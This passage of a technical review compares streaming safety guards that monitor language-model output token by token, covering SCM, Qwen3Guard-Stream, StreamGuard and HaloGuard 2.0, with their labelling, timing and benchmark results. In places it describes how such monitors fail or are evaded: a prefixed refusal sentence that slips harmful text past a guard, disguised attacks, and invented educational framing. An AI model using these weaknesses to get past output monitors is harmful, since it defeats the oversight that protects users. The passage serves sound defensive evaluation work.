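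SCM cannot be following the prompt rule, which stops every safe answer to a harmful prompt. Even if all of SCM's false alarms fell on those answers, it would have stopped only about 6% of them. SCM clearly uses the response, but it may not need to recognise much in it. When the prompt is harmful, what matters most is whether the model refuses or complies, and this is often clear from an opening such as "I'm sorry" or "Sure". A guard that learned only to tell refusal from compliance could score very well on FineHarm, and 18% of a response is more than enough text for that.

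Such a guard would still be useful against people who ask for something harmful outright. It would be much less useful when an innocent question leads to a harmful answer. FineHarm contains only 160 examples of that, about 16 of them in the test split, so SCM could have missed all 16 and lost 1.2 points of recall. A better test is to pair safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, as HaloGuard 2.0's developers did.

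### Early or late compared with the onset

The 18% is also counted from the start of the response, not from the point where the harm begins. Li and colleagues found harmful words spread roughly evenly across the responses, and concluded that SCM was unlikely to have learned a shortcut based on position. But the words would also be spread evenly if many responses were harmful from beginning to end.

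According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start. The sentence-by-sentence guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) stops harmful answers early, which the paper attributes to the harmful content starting in the first sentence or two. If the same is true of FineHarm, a stop after 18% of the response often comes dozens of words too late.

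In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem. In 300 responses from several datasets, SCM-7B tended to stop before the first token that annotators had marked as explicitly harmful. Fang and colleagues see this as a sign that the monitor reacts to keywords. However, they were promoting a rival guard, and they chose responses in which the harmful passage was easy to locate. They also defined harm more narrowly than FineHarm, which includes merely sensitive sentences, so some of these stops would count as timely under the FineHarm labels SCM learned from.

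SCM may well flag some responses too late and others too early, and the average of 18% would hide both. FineHarm's word labels mark where the harm begins in each harmful response, so SCM's delay could be measured from that point.

Li and colleagues give an example of a stop that anticipates harm for a good reason. A response begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity", and offers a guide. SCM detects "However" as a sign of the harmful content that follows. Li and colleagues also note that SCM mostly stops on verbs and nouns, which they take as evidence that it responds to harmful actions and their objects. This is weaker evidence, because function words never had harmful labels.

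### Results on other data

Li and colleagues tested SCM on two datasets from other sources, and its accuracy fell sharply. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, the 7B version had a macro F1 of 70.08. It caught only 43% of the harmful examples, and fewer than half of its alarms were right. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech and harmless statements, its macro F1 was 70.88. It still did better than two older toxicity classifiers on both datasets. The fall is partly due to the change of task, because a guard trained to detect answers to dangerous requests can't necessarily detect subtle prejudice.

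The later tests by Fang and colleagues are closer to SCM's intended use, since they involve model responses to user prompts. SCM-7B's F1 for harmful responses was 83.4 on BeaverTails, 80.4 on Aegis2.0 and 59.8 on SafeRLHF, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. Its average across the first three was 74.5, similar to the other trained streaming guards (73.2 to 77.0). Conventional full-response guards also did poorly on SafeRLHF, with none above 64, so that result probably reflects the dataset more than the monitor. Even so, the near-perfect scores on FineHarm don't carry over to other data. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) caught nearly all harmful responses by applying a calibrated threshold to SCM-1.5B's scores, but that test also used FineHarm.

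FineHarm may make other guards look better at timing, too. The Sing Team's benchmark includes many responses that turn harmful only after a substantial safe passage. The team measured how often a guard gives a randomly chosen harmful token a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It did not test SCM, but for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, another streaming guard, the figure was 95% on FineHarm and only 87% on the hand-checked part of the team's own benchmark.

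Li and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by parts of speech can miss harm that depends on meaning and context, and that SCM may fail on kinds of harm its training data doesn't cover. They recommend that companies train versions on their own data and rules. This would also address an objection from Kelp's developers that datasets like FineHarm contain text from older models or from people, which may differ from what the protected model would write.

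## Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard: judging the text so far or its likely continuation

FineHarm's labels mark which words are harmful, but they don't show how a guard should score text that is harmless so far and will probably turn harmful. Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb and the model begins "Sure, you will need the following". Those words are harmless, but most ways of finishing the answer could hurt someone. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in October 2025, learns to score this prefix as safe and to react at the first token that makes the text itself unsafe. StreamGuard, from April 2026, learns to predict how harmful the likely continuations are, so it should give the same prefix a high score. Both guards' training labels come from rollouts, which are continuations that language models generate many times for each prefix.

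### Locating the first unsafe token

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe two kinds of guard, each in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen is a full-response guard, trained on more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream needs a label for every token, but human annotators often disagree about the exact token at which a response turns harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore located it automatically in responses they already knew to be unsafe:

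1. They cut the response after each token and had several language models continue the prefix.
2. Qwen3Guard-Gen judged each completed response, prefix included. The prefix met the first condition if at least 85% of these responses came out as unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human labels in a pilot test.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, read the prefix alone and judged whether it was already unsafe. Its instructions told it not to guess what would come next.
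4. The first token that met both conditions became the onset. That token and all later ones received the response's label, and all earlier ones counted as safe.

For prefix P_i and its k rollouts R_i1 to R_ik, the condition in step 2 is

(1/k) Σ_j 1[Qwen3Guard-Gen rates P_i + R_ij unsafe or controversial] ≥ 0.85.

"Sure, you will need the following" would probably meet this condition and fail the one in step 3. Zhao and colleagues added step 3 for such cases, because language models can easily continue a harmless prefix in a harmful way. The rollouts probably affect the labels less than one would expect from the compute they use. Once a prefix contains a dangerous instruction, every completed response contains it too, so nearly all of them should count as unsafe. The rollouts matter mainly when the large model is too strict, for instance about an alarming phrase that most continuations turn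 into a warning.

Unlike in FineHarm, every token after the onset has the same label, including "the" and "of". One answer in the team's test data, about carbon monoxide poisoning, turns unsafe in the second of its four sentences and ends with advice on ventilation. In training, that advice would be labeled unsafe too. This does little harm in a guard that stops the response at the onset, because the guard never reaches the later text.

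The guard itself is a Qwen3 model with one small classifier for the prompt and another for the response. For each response token, the classifier gives probabilities for the level of risk and the category of harm. The training loss for a response of T tokens is

L_r = (1/T) Σ_t (L_risk,t + L_cat,t),

where the category term applies only to unsafe and controversial tokens. Every token has equal weight, so a guard that reacts ten tokens late in a 400-token response gets only 2.5% of the tokens wrong. The loss therefore puts little pressure on the guard to be exact about the onset.

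### Strict and loose modes

Zhao and colleagues noticed that a guard becomes more permissive if its training data contain more safe examples, which changes its verdict on borderline cases. To find these cases, they split the training data in half and trained a strict and a permissive model on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the researchers labelled an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed. The "controversial" class therefore contains cases whose label depends on the training mix, which are not necessarily the cases that people disagree about.

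*Qwen3Guard*, Alibaba Cloud's announcement of the guards, explains that a service can treat controversial text as unsafe or safe, depending on the application. Zhao and colleagues call these the strict and loose modes. The choice makes a large difference on prompts. On one set of prompts from OpenAI, the F1 of the 8B streaming guard rises from 74.0 in strict mode to 80.3 in loose mode, while on the Aegis prompts it falls from 85.7 to 75.5. On English responses, the mode changes F1 by at most 1.5 points. The exception among the response test sets is a Chinese one on politically sensitive topics, where F1 falls from 90.9 in strict mode to 70.5 in loose mode.

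### Two flags in a row

Qwen3Guard-Stream stops a response at a token only if it has flagged both that token and the one before. A single flag therefore does not stop the response, and the rule delays a correct alarm by only one token. If each token of a safe response had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the rule would reduce the share of 500-token responses stopped from 39% to about 0.05%. In practice, however, false flags come in runs, and the rule gives almost no protection against a run of 25.

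Unlike SCM's rule, this one requires consecutive flags, which makes sense because Qwen's labels have no gaps after the onset.

With this rule, the streaming guards scored two to three points below their full-response siblings:

| Size | English responses: full-response guard | English responses: streaming guard | Chinese responses: full-response guard | Chinese responses: streaming guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
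| 0.6B | 82.0 | 79.2 | 84.9 | 81.9 |
| 4B | 83.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| 8B | 83.9 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 85.0 |

These are average F1 scores, and for each dataset Zhao and colleagues used whichever mode did better, which a service can't know in advance. The comparison hardly changes with strict mode throughout, where the 8B full-response guard averages 83.6 on the English responses and the streaming guard 80.9. The loss is much smaller than the 10 to 14 points that the larger full-response guards lost on prefixes in Li and colleagues' test, although the datasets differ. The biggest gaps at 8B in strict mode are on SafeRLHF (70.5 against 64.6) and XSTest (92.1 against 87.5). XSTest uses many harmless questions that sound dangerous to test for excessive caution, so it makes sense that a guard without the full answer would do worse there.

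Qwen3Guard-Stream also takes much less compute than running Qwen3Guard-Gen repeatedly. For a 512-token response, Qwen3Guard-Gen processes 4,352 tokens in total if it rereads the whole response so far after every 32 tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processes 512.

### A timing test in which harm starts early

To test the guard's timing, Zhao and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first sentence in which a response became unsafe or controversial. They kept only the responses on which the annotators agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. In the remaining 813, the guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence almost 86% of the time. Another 569 responses included the model's reasoning, which is informal and poorly structured, before its answer. The guard detected the harm in these responses within 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

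The StreamGuard paper uses the 813 responses with a different measure. An alarm is on time if it comes before the end of the marked sentence, even if the sentence hasn't begun, and late if it comes afterwards. If the guard never raises an alarm, the result is a miss. This measure doesn't penalise premature stops. Since all 813 responses are harmful, a guard that stopped every response at the second token would get a perfect score.

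In 91% of these responses, the first sentence is already harmful, so the test mostly measures whether a guard reacts within one sentence. Only the other 73 or so, which open with a harmless sentence, could show whether a guard waits for the harm, anticipates it or bases its verdict on the prompt.

The early stops that Fang and colleagues found in SCM also occurred in the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, although it was trained to flag the first unsafe token. This may be partly because Fang and colleagues' annotators marked only explicitly harmful tokens. If a sentence begins "To make the explosive, mix", an alarm on "explosive" counts as early because it comes before the first harmful detail, even though it falls within the harmful sentence.

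### Predicting the average continuation

StreamGuard's training target is the expected harm of the finished response. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of the response, y₁ to y_t, the target is

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[h(x, y₁…y_t, Y)],

where Y is a random continuation and h is a judge's harm score for the complete response. Nobody can compute this average over all possible continuations, so the developers estimated it from K rollouts:

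V̂ = (1/K) Σ_k h(x, y₁…y_t, Y_k).

Each of StreamGuard's training targets came from 16 rollouts, four from each of two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. If the judge scores only 0 or 1 and finds 12 of the 16 harmful, the target is 0.75. The judge was the 8B Qwen3Guard in strict mode, so StreamGuard learned what counts as harmful from a competing family of guards.

A small classifier on top of a language model gives each prefix a score p, and training moves p towards the target. A common loss for targets between 0 and 1 is cross-entropy,

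−V̂ log p − (1 − V̂) log(1 − p).

With a target of 0.75, this loss is 0.56 at p = 0.75, but 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.79 at 0.95. The loss is lowest when p matches the actual risk, so it penalizes overconfidence even when harm is likely. Squared error is also lowest there. By default, StreamGuard flags a prefix when p exceeds 0.5, and like Qwen3Guard-Stream, it ignores isolated flags.

Li and colleagues' cruder method copies the response's label to every token. This amounts to making the same estimate with a single rollout, the response the model actually wrote, so the estimate can only be 0 or 1. With 16 rollouts and a true value of 0.75, the typical sampling error is about 0.11.

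Sampling 16 rollouts after every token of a 500-token response would mean generating 8,000 continuations. The developers found that labeling only the first 64 tokens and every eighth token after that gave practically the same results with about 1,900. They also sampled rollouts only for harmful prompts, assuming that a harmless prompt never leads to a harmful response. FineHarm contains 160 counterexamples, and HaloGuard 2.0's developers included such cases in their training data.

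### Choosing the rollouts

Which continuations are likely depends on the model that writes them. StreamGuard's developers trained versions of the 8B guard with different rollout models, and others in which the target was the highest or lowest score among the rollouts instead of the mean:

| Training target | On time | Missed | False alarm rate on XSTest | Average F1 on six response datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
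| Mean, four rollout models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Mean, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 80.9 |
| Mean, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 80.4 |
| Highest score, four models | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Lowest score, four models | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Replacing Llama 3 with Qwen2.5 as the only source of rollouts lowered the on-time rate by eight points. This is probably because Qwen2.5 more often steered a doubtful opening to a safe ending, which would lower the targets and make the guard wait longer. Differences between models also matter when the guard is in use. StreamGuard will overestimate the risk if the protected model refuses more often than the rollout models did, and underestimate it if the protected model refuses less often.

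Comparison with the version trained on the lowest score is the fairest test of forecasting, because the base model, training responses and judge stay the same. That version's target is high only if all 16 continuations are harmful, which usually means that the prefix is already harmful or that harm is almost certain. It therefore resembles a guard trained to find the first unsafe token. Changing the target from the lowest score to the mean raised the on-time rate from 82.5% to 92.6%, while the false alarm rate on XSTest rose only from 4.1% to 4.5%. Forecasting seems to produce earlier alarms, at least when harm begins in the first sentence.

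### StreamGuard against Qwen3Guard-Stream

In the direct comparison of the 8B models, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the 813 harmful responses on time and missed 4.9% (about 40). Qwen3Guard-Stream, in strict mode, flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9% (about 64). The two guards had similar false alarm rates on XSTest, and StreamGuard had a higher average F1 on the six response datasets (81.9 against 80.4).

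The 8B guards differ in more than their labels, since StreamGuard is built on Llama 3 and Qwen3Guard-Stream on Qwen3. StreamGuard's developers also trained smaller versions on other base models. They could reuse the targets because each belongs to a piece of text, whatever tokens a model cuts it into. One version uses Qwen3-0.6B, which allows a closer comparison with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream:

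| Guard, 0.6B | On time | Late | Missed | False alarm rate on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard | 92.3% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.2% |

StreamGuard missed half as many harmful responses with almost the same false alarm rate. The training data still differed, and StreamGuard's developers trained it on data from the same collections as three of the six response datasets. However, the 8B version's largest gains in F1 were on two of the other datasets, SafeRLHF and XSTest.

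The difference between the two guards is smaller than the effect of changing StreamGuard's rollout models. With rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone, the 8B StreamGuard missed 7.8%, about as many as Qwen3Guard-Stream, and was on time less often. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for StreamGuard's particular mixture of rollouts than for forecasting in general.

### Stopping text that is still harmless

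The best argument for forecasting is that it can prevent all of the harm, because the guard can stop the response when harm is likely but not yet written. A guard that waits for the first unsafe token lets that token through, and the two-token rule and the software's lag let more through. This matters most for short harms such as threats, which may appear on the screen in full before the guard stops the response.

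But if the service stopped 1,000 responses at prefixes with a forecast of 0.75, it would prevent about 750 harmful responses and cut off about 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones would have become refusals. For example, after "To build a bomb, first you must", a model may go on to say that it can't help, but the user would see an interruption instead of that explanation.

The forecast also doesn't show how soon the harm will come. A prefix that ends three paragraphs before the first dangerous instruction can have the same score as one that ends two words before it. In the first case, there would be almost no risk in waiting for another sentence, which might show that the model is refusing. Forecasting therefore has little advantage for long recipes, because a guard still has time to react once the instructions begin.

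These tests of StreamGuard provide little evidence of how many harmless responses it cuts off in this way. The timing set has only harmful responses, and XSTest's safe responses mostly answer harmless questions. The relevant cases are responses that begin doubtfully but end safely after a harmful prompt. A developer could count these interruptions by letting the model finish its response after each alarm, ideally several times, and recording how often the result was harmless.

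On current evidence, it seems reasonable to use forecasts for short, severe harms and to wait until harmful text appears in long technical answers, but a service that must use one threshold for everything can't do both.

### Using a forecast to overrule an alarm

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to cancel false alarms. For example, a streaming guard may stop a text on preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B monitors the response, and each alarm triggers a second model. The second model summarises what will probably come next, reasons about the prefix and the summary together, and makes its own classification. The system stops the response only if both models classify it as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues required the same kind of agreement to place the onset in their training labels, but *FreoStream* applies it while the response is being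 generated.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-4o's answers to sensitive but harmless questions from four datasets, and on answers to harmful requests disguised by four attack methods. They had removed plain refusals from both groups, and GPT-5 judged the results:

| Guard | Harmless answers blocked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| The same guard after further training | 28.7% | 12.0% |
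| Further training plus the verifier | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 11.4% | 24.0% |

With the verifier, the share of harmless answers that were blocked fell by three quarters, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose by only half a percentage point. (Another table in the paper gives 16.7% and 17.9% for the 8B guard, so that guard's row is less certain.) The training data included two of the four attack methods and harmless questions from the collection behind one of the four datasets, which probably helped. But blocking also fell sharply on the other three datasets, such as from 14.6% to 1.5% on MorBench.

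The first row also shows how much a false alarm rate depends on the test set. The same small guard stopped 7.1% of the safe responses in XSTest, but half of GPT-4o's answers to the questions in OR-Bench-Hard, one of Wang and colleagues' four datasets.

The verifier has two weaknesses. It runs while the response continues, so the user may keep reading harmful text until the check finishes. The verifier's reasoning can be up to 1,024 tokens long. If the check took one second, a model writing 50 tokens a second would show 50 more tokens. Wang and colleagues report that total processing time hardly increased, but this doesn't measure how much harmful text the user sees during the check. The verifier also considers stated purposes, which attackers can invent. In the paper's example of a corrected mistake, the verifier allows an answer to a request for a step-by-step guide to constructing a hypothetical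 fraud because the request is framed as educational.

### Rewinding the response

An early alarm does less damage if the service lets the model try again. Zhao and colleagues combined the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens in a buffer. After an alarm, CARE rewinds the response and steers the model towards a safer continuation, retrying up to five times. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, Qwen3-4B's share of safe responses, as judged by a larger Qwen model, rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Response quality also improved.

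Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. When the model reasoned before answering, the wait rose to 101 tokens and the share of safe responses reached only 72.0%. Rewinding suits a forecasting guard particularly well because, if the model was about to refuse anyway, it can still do so on the next attempt. The false alarm then delays the answer briefly instead of blocking it.

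## HaloGuard 2.0: testing whether a guard reads the response or only the prompt

A guard that stops a response before the onset may have detected signs in the response that harmful content was coming, or it may have reacted to the prompt and would have stopped any answer to it. In November 2026, Lenin and colleagues at Astroware AI, a company that develops guards, described a test that distinguishes these two cases. They gave their guard pairs of responses to the same prompt, one harmful and one safe. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 failed the test, so they retrained it.

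The guard is a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and a small classifier that estimates, at every response token, the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It runs behind the company's earlier guard, which checks prompts. That guard's training data, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), matched each kind of harmful request with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar words, so that the guard would learn to recognise intent instead of vocabulary. HaloGuard 2.0 applies the same idea to responses.

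### A corpus in which harm starts at the first word

The first training corpus contained 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 were unsafe. The unsafe responses came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to start answering immediately. As a result, only 3,122 of them (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. In all the others, every token had the same label, so the guard almost never had to change its classification partway through a response. It could classify the response at the first token, based almost entirely on the prompt, and keep that label to the end.

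However, a guard that read only the prompt would not have scored well. About 264,000 of the responses were to prompts from harmful categories, and flagging all of them would have stopped at least 119,000 (36%) of the safe responses. (The same rule would stop 37.5% of the safe responses in FineHarm.) To do better, the guard also had to recognise refusals and harmless answers, but these can often be recognised from their opening words. An earlier HaloGuard model did depend on openings, since an attacker could get a harmful answer past it by putting one sentence of refusal in front.

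### One prompt, two responses

The test set has 332 prompts, each with one response that turns harmful partway through and a twin that stays safe. Lenin and colleagues fixed the set before generating any data for the retraining, and it shares no prompts with the training data. A guard handles a pair correctly if it stops the unsafe response and lets the safe one finish.

The table shows the first guard's results. For comparison, the last column shows what would happen if a guard with the same recall and false alarm rate judged each twin independently.

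| Guard stops | First guard | If the verdicts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe response (correct) | 13.9% | 32% |
| Both responses | 45.8% | 27% |
| Neither response | 40.4% | 22% |
| Only the safe twin | 0% | 18% |

The guard gave both twins the same verdict in 86% of pairs, so its verdict depended mainly on something the twins share. The prompt is the obvious candidate, but twins also share a topic and much of their vocabulary. We can't tell from the table whether the guard reacted to the prompt or to alarming words in the responses.

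The timing of the alarms suggests that the prompt triggers them. On the unsafe responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the unsafe content began. In an intermediate version of the guard, 37% of the false alarms on public benchmarks came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, that version gave a score of 0.59 to safe responses that it later flagged and 0.24 to those it didn't, a gap too large for one token of text to explain.

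Lenin and colleagues also argue that a guard that read the responses would sometimes stop the harmless response in a pair and allow the harmful one, which their guard never did. This is unconvincing, because a perfect guard would never make that mistake either. In the roughly 46 pairs where the verdicts differed, the guard stopped the harmful response every time, so it must have used some information from the responses, though far too little.

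### Retraining on matched pairs

Lenin and colleagues first tried relabeling about 19,000 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They then sorted the guard's mistakes into types and generated 106,043 new responses to correct them. The types included safe answers to alarming prompts, innocent uses of words such as "coke", and responses that refuse and then comply. Each safe response was paired with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length, so a guard that looked only at the prompt would get one of the two wrong.

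The same model wrote both twins. In an earlier version of the data, different models had written them, and training on that version raised the guard's score on the 332 test pairs from 13.9% to 88%. But its average F1 on six public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this discrepancy to style, since a guard can learn to tell which model wrote the text instead of recognising harm.

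That explanation works only if the twins in the test set also differed in style, which makes a high score hard to interpret. The test pairs also come from the same pipeline as the new training data, so they favour any model trained on that data. Neither problem explains the first guard's poor score, because a difference in style would have made the pairs easier to tell apart. Lenin and colleagues do not give a pair score for the model they released.

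### Extra weight near the onset

Just over half of the new unsafe responses (51.2%) begin with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The developers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the onset was. (The Qwen team had to estimate it from rollouts.) Tokens before the onset have the label 0, and the rest have the label 1. The training loss is

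L = Σ_t w_t CE(y_t, p_t) / Σ_t w_t,

where CE is the cross-entropy between the label y_t and the guard's probability p_t. In responses that turn from safe to unsafe, the weight w_t is λ for tokens within 16 of the onset. All other tokens have a weight of 1.

The retraining used λ = 3. If a 400-token response turns harmful in the middle and the guard reacts ten tokens late, those ten tokens carry 6.4% of the total weight instead of 2.5%. The weighting also penalizes false alarms just before the onset three times as heavily as usual. It adds no extra penalty for an alarm at the first token of such a response, so it mainly improves the timing near the onset. The matched pairs discourage the guard from judging by the prompt.

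λ was even higher, at 5, when Lenin and colleagues trained the first guard. It made little difference there because so few unsafe responses had any safe text before the onset.

### Averaging two models

The developers trained a copy of the first guard on the new responses alone. In an early round, this corrective model had an average F1 of 69.1 on the six benchmarks, below the first guard's 72.8. A new model trained from scratch on both sets of data scored 70.7. Lenin and colleagues report that the corrective model no longer relied on the prompt, but that its scores were so close together that no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses as well as before.

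They therefore averaged the two models:

θ_released = ½ θ_first + ½ θ_corrective,

where θ stands for all the parameters of a model. The result is a single model of the same size, so it costs no more to run. Averaging parameters can work in this case because one model started as a copy of the other.

But averaging undoes part of the correction. In another early round, Lenin and colleagues compared models under the same trigger rule. Onset recall here measures how well a guard catches harm that begins partway through a response.

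| Model | Onset recall | Average F1 on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

They released an equal average, which has the better F1. But if most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, as the Sing Team reports, catching harm that starts later does little to raise F1. A service that already screens prompts needs an output guard mainly for those later cases, and might do better with a model closer to the corrective one, an option Lenin and colleagues acknowledge. That model would make more errors of other kinds, but the drop in F1 doesn't show whether these would be misses or false alarms.

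### One very high score or two fairly high ones

HaloGuard 2.0 stops a response at the first token t for which

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_{t−1} ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70.

Consecutive scores of 0.72 and 0.74 stop the response, as does a single score of 0.98. Scores of 0.72, 0.40 and 0.74 do not, because the two high scores are not consecutive.

The second condition works like Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of two flags in a row. Lenin and colleagues added the first so that the guard could stop very short harmful answers, and they considered only rules that could stop a harmful response of one to three tokens. A rule that waits for a long run of high scores can miss every such response and still do well on benchmarks, where they are rare. However, the first condition means that one wrong score can again stop a safe response.

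Lenin and colleagues chose both thresholds by searching for the values that gave the best results on the six benchmarks. To check how much this inflated the guard's scores, they chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half. The average F1 was 83.3 instead of 83.6, so choosing thresholds on the test data made little difference.

### Results and serving cost

From the first guard to the released one, average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6:

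| Benchmark | F1 | False alarm rate | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.6 → 96.4 | 0% → 0% | 15.5% → 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 71.7 → 81.7 | 28.5% → 17.7% | 31.2% → 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 72.3 → 83.0 | 26.0% → 18.3% | 32.5% → 19.4% |
| XSTest | 68.0 → 85.4 | 14.1% → 5.4% | 14.1% → 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1 → 83.5 | 27.7% → 27.0% | 23.9% → 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 58.9 → 71.9 | 14.1% → 4.9% | 28.7% → 30.1% |
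| All responses together | | 23.0% → 14.3% | 30.2% → 19.5% |

F1 rose most on XSTest and WildGuardTest, which consist mainly of safe responses, many to prompts that sound harmful. A guard that judges by the prompt does badly on such data, so the gains fit the diagnosis. But the released guard misses almost a third of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, slightly more than before, and its false alarm rate on Aegis 2.0 hardly changed.

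The best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, with 4 billion parameters, averages 81.0 on these benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0's lead comes from HarmBench and SafeRLHF, where it scores 12 and 14 points higher. On the other four benchmarks, the Qwen guard averages 83.5 and HaloGuard about 81.

The benchmarks also influenced the training. Lenin and colleagues kept exact and near copies of test examples out of the training data, but they designed some of the new responses to target kinds of error the guard had made on the same six test sets. The check on the thresholds doesn't correct for this, so the guard's F1 on unfamiliar data is probably lower than 83.6. A fairer comparison with other guards would need a benchmark the company had not used in development.

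Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version and attributed 19% to wrong benchmark labels and 18% to policy differences. Some of the errors counted against the guard may therefore not be real mistakes, though the company was judging its own product.

A second version of the guard covers 17 languages and has an F1 of 83.1 on a multilingual test. Most of its training data have only one label per response, so the developers treated every unsafe non-English response as unsafe from the first token. The same conditions led to the shortcut in English, but Lenin and colleagues do not report a matched-pair test for this version.

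When 64 responses share one processor, the English guard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token per response. A step takes about as long after 1,024 tokens as after 128, because three quarters of the network's layers store the text so far in a fixed-size summary.

### The same shortcut in other guards

Other researchers had already found that full-response guards rely heavily on the prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, replaced responses with a blank space and used three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guards, to classify them. A blank response is always safe, but the third version gave it an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. The two older versions showed the same pattern.

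Guards rarely see blank responses in training, so their scores for them may not be typical. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used real text in a mirror image of the HaloGuard test. They attached the same safe response once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one, for 250 responses, and measured how much more often each guard called the response unsafe after the unsafe prompt:

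| Guard | Increase in "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 points |
| WildGuard | 30.8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 points |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 points |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 points |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | 0 points |

The Qwen3Guard model here is the full-response version, whose classifications helped produce the training labels for both Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard. If it misclassified completed responses because of their prompts, both streaming guards may have learned some of that bias.

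NemoGuard and ShieldGemma have separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which may be why they avoid the problem. ShieldGemma also misses many harmful responses at the standard threshold, so its result is less impressive than it looks. LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own product, compares how probable the response's words would be if the response were safe and if it were unsafe, so its score depends directly on the response.

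Some influence from the prompt is legitimate, since "Sure, here is the recipe" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a guard can't see the prompt while judging the response. With the prompt hidden, Llama Guard 3 raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful responses. When the prompt was harmful and the response safe, it wrongly called both harmful in 4% of cases with the prompt visible and 1% with it hidden. When both were harmful, it recognised only the prompt as harmful in 16% of cases with the prompt visible and 26% with it hidden.

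Training on suitable data may work better. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected seven models' answers to the same 6,000 prompts and trained five classifiers on them. They then tested each classifier with and without the response. Four had an F1 of 53 to 54 from the prompt alone and 65 to 70 with the response, so the prompt accounted for most of their performance. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, which had earlier done badly with blank responses, went from 13 to 81, so after training it depended almost entirely on the response.

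The evidence about other streaming guards is less direct. Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops of SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream to keywords. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream blocked 28.4% of harmless answers to sensitive questions, while a guard that saw only the questions blocked 26.2%. The similar averages could be a coincidence, because on one of the four datasets the streaming guard blocked twice as many answers as the prompt-only guard. The streaming guard must have used the responses, because it let through only 17% of disguised attacks, compared with 56% for the prompt-only guard.

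Lenin and colleagues report pair results only for their own models. The data from Mishra and colleagues could provide a similar test that doesn't depend on one company's pipeline. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18, so about 490 prompts have both safe and harmful answers from ordinary models. The answers would differ in style, and many of the harmful ones may be harmful from the start, so they would reveal little about timing. But if a streaming guard gave the same verdict to both answers in most pairs, it would probably be judging the prompt.

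## Constitutional Classifiers and activation probes: the cost of scoring every token

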